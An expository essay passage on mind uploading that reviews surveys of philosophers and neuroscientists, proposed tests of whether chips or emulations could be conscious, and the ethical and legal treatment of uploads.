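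The same survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds her elsewhere from new matter. Of those who answered, 35.2 per cent chose survival and 40.1 per cent chose death. A larger share chose death for uploading, which may reflect doubts about computers, since a teletransporter produces another living brain. But more philosophers answered the teletransporter question, so part of the gap could be due to who answered.

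Agar suspected that philosophers of mind, if polled, would show some hostility to Searle. In the survey, 67 per cent of respondents said the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and 18 per cent said it does. But these respondents came from every branch of philosophy, and someone can agree with Searle about the room without agreeing with him about every computer. When respondents were asked which groups have some conscious members, 39 per cent included future AI systems and 27 per cent rejected them.

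Using the 27.5 per cent as a probability of survival would be a mistake. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of those who answered the uploading question had chosen to answer more than the minimum number of questions. A philosopher could vote for death because the upload would feel nothing or because it would be someone else, so the survey gives no separate figures for c and i. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that such surveys are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on it.

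Opinions about uploading also vary with beliefs and feelings that have little to do with whether it would work. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that people who did not believe in an afterlife approved of mind uploading more than people who were certain there was one. Earlier research linked approval with an interest in science fiction and with fear of death. Such hopes and fears probably affect whether people expect to survive uploading, as well as whether they approve of it.

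In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70 per cent agreed that it does so mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. The neuroscientists also considered a hypothetical animal brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold. Their median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that an emulation built from its structure could, in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62 per cent if recordings of the same animal's brain cells were also available.

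Respondents disagreed more than these medians suggest. When they were asked only whether anyone could decode at least some memories from such a brain, their answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so the median of 41 per cent represents neither group. Response rates were 12 per cent among memory specialists and 7 per cent among the other neuroscientists. In written comments, some participants called their own answers "wild speculation".

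The survey covered whether technicians could make an accurate emulation at all. It has no bearing on c or i, because it did not cover whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same individual. Someone who wants her brain preserved now, hoping to be uploaded later, has to multiply her chance of survival by the chance that technicians can make an accurate emulation. With the median of 40 per cent, p falls from 30 to 12 per cent, before she allows for damage while she is dying or for the chance that nobody ever scans her brain. A woman who is offered uploading in the future will be better placed, because engineers can check an emulation's memory by asking it questions.

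### Tests that might change the odds

Agar considers a small trial in which surgeons remove the parts of your brain that do arithmetic, keep them safe, and put in an implant that calculates in much the same way. They ask whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels different. You might notice nothing even if the implant had no thoughts, because you may be aware only of the answer and not of how you reached it. Agar compares this to Alzheimer's disease, in which patients often discover a loss only when they fail at something they used to do. The implant would prevent any such failure, so you could lose part of your mind without finding out.

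The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a more ambitious version, the *chip test*, in which surgeons replace brain areas known to support conscious experience with chips. If the patient reports losing part of her experience, that chip has failed. If she reports no change after several replacements, Schneider takes this as evidence that chips can support consciousness.

In 2021 David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied that the test has the same problem as Chalmers's story of Joe, because anyone who distrusts the chips will also distrust the patient's report of "no change". They still think the test has some value for people whose theories give them reason to trust the report.

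A failed test would also be hard to interpret. If a patient with a chip in her visual cortex said that colours had vanished, the chip might be made of the wrong material, or it might be sending the wrong signals. Engineers would have to improve it and try again. If every chip failed, however accurate its signals were, that would be evidence against uploading. But a chip that sent exactly the right signals could not make her complain.

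Watanabe proposes connecting a living hemisphere to an artificial one as a route to uploading, but the connection could also test whether the machine supports experience. Each hemisphere handles vision for the opposite side of the scene, so someone who loses her right visual cortex can no longer see things on her left. Suppose engineers replace her right hemisphere with a machine and connect it to her living left hemisphere the way the original was connected. If she then sees both sides of the scene, she seems to have learned first-hand that the machine supports experience.

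This test has an advantage over the arithmetic implant because seeing half a room is a rich experience that would be hard to overlook. A defender can add that the links between the hemispheres probably carry too little detail for the living half to construct the missing half of the scene by itself. But if the machine sends exactly the signals a living right hemisphere would have sent, she will say she sees the whole room whether or not the machine has any experience. The test would convince people who already think she could not be wrong about seeing the whole room.

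Agar also considers asking people who have already uploaded. But as with Joe's reports, a perfect functional duplicate would give the same answers whether or not it was conscious. Hearing those answers, or seeing it pass any of the other tests, shouldn't change how confident anyone is that it is conscious.

Research on living brains is more likely to change it, though only modestly. Suppose experiments discredited every theory in the causal-structure group, and the woman in the example divided its 20 per cent between her other two views in proportion to their weights. Her credence that the upload would be conscious would rise from 50 to 60 per cent. That would matter little to a healthy person, but it might persuade someone for whom the choice was close.

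### Two kinds of caution

The burden of proof in a decision about uploads should depend on who would suffer if the decision were mistaken, so it won't always fall on the same side. A company that offers to slice up a healthy woman's brain to upload her needs strong evidence that she will survive, because she will die if it is wrong. If an upload already exists and the company wants to delete it to free some storage, the company needs strong evidence that the upload feels nothing.

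The same credence that an upload would be conscious can justify caution both about uploading and about experimenting on uploads. A 50 per cent chance is too low for a healthy person to stake her life on, and far too high for engineers to run an experiment that would be agony if the upload could feel it. Even a 5 per cent chance would be a reason not to run the experiment merely out of curiosity.

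Whether to upload depends on c × i, the chance that the upload would be conscious multiplied by the chance that it would be the original person. How to treat an existing upload depends mainly on c, because if it is conscious, its pain matters even if it is not the person whose memories it has. So even someone who is sure that uploading kills the original has no excuse for treating the upload cruelly.

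Treating an upload as conscious also has drawbacks. In discussing AI systems, Shiller and colleagues point out that we could wrong conscious machines by treating them as tools, but could also neglect people and animals for the sake of machines that feel nothing. If a fire crew could save either a woman or the computer running an upload, it would be reasonable to save the woman, because there is no comparable doubt that she is conscious. We would give up much less by avoiding needless harm to an upload than by giving it an equal claim on everything people need.

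The law could not leave an upload's identity undecided for long either. Walker suggests that if the arguments about identity are evenly balanced, society may choose between them on practical grounds. He imagines a man who commits murder and then steps into a machine that destroys him and builds a replica. If the law treats the replica as a new person, nobody is left to punish, and anyone who believes he would survive replication could use it to escape punishment for murder. This is a good reason to hold replicas and uploads responsible for what their originals did, but it is not evidence that the murderer survived. A woman deciding whether to upload should not take the law's willingness to give the robot her name and debts as reassurance that she would survive.

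A nondestructive scan leaves the original alive and able to watch how the upload gets on. Agar accepts that this removes the risk of death, but he opposes such scans because he doubts that people could live safely beside machines whose powers kept growing. His objection is weaker if the upload is no more capable than the woman it came from. Even then, she could not treat it as a trial run and switch it off afterward, because it might be conscious and want to go on living.
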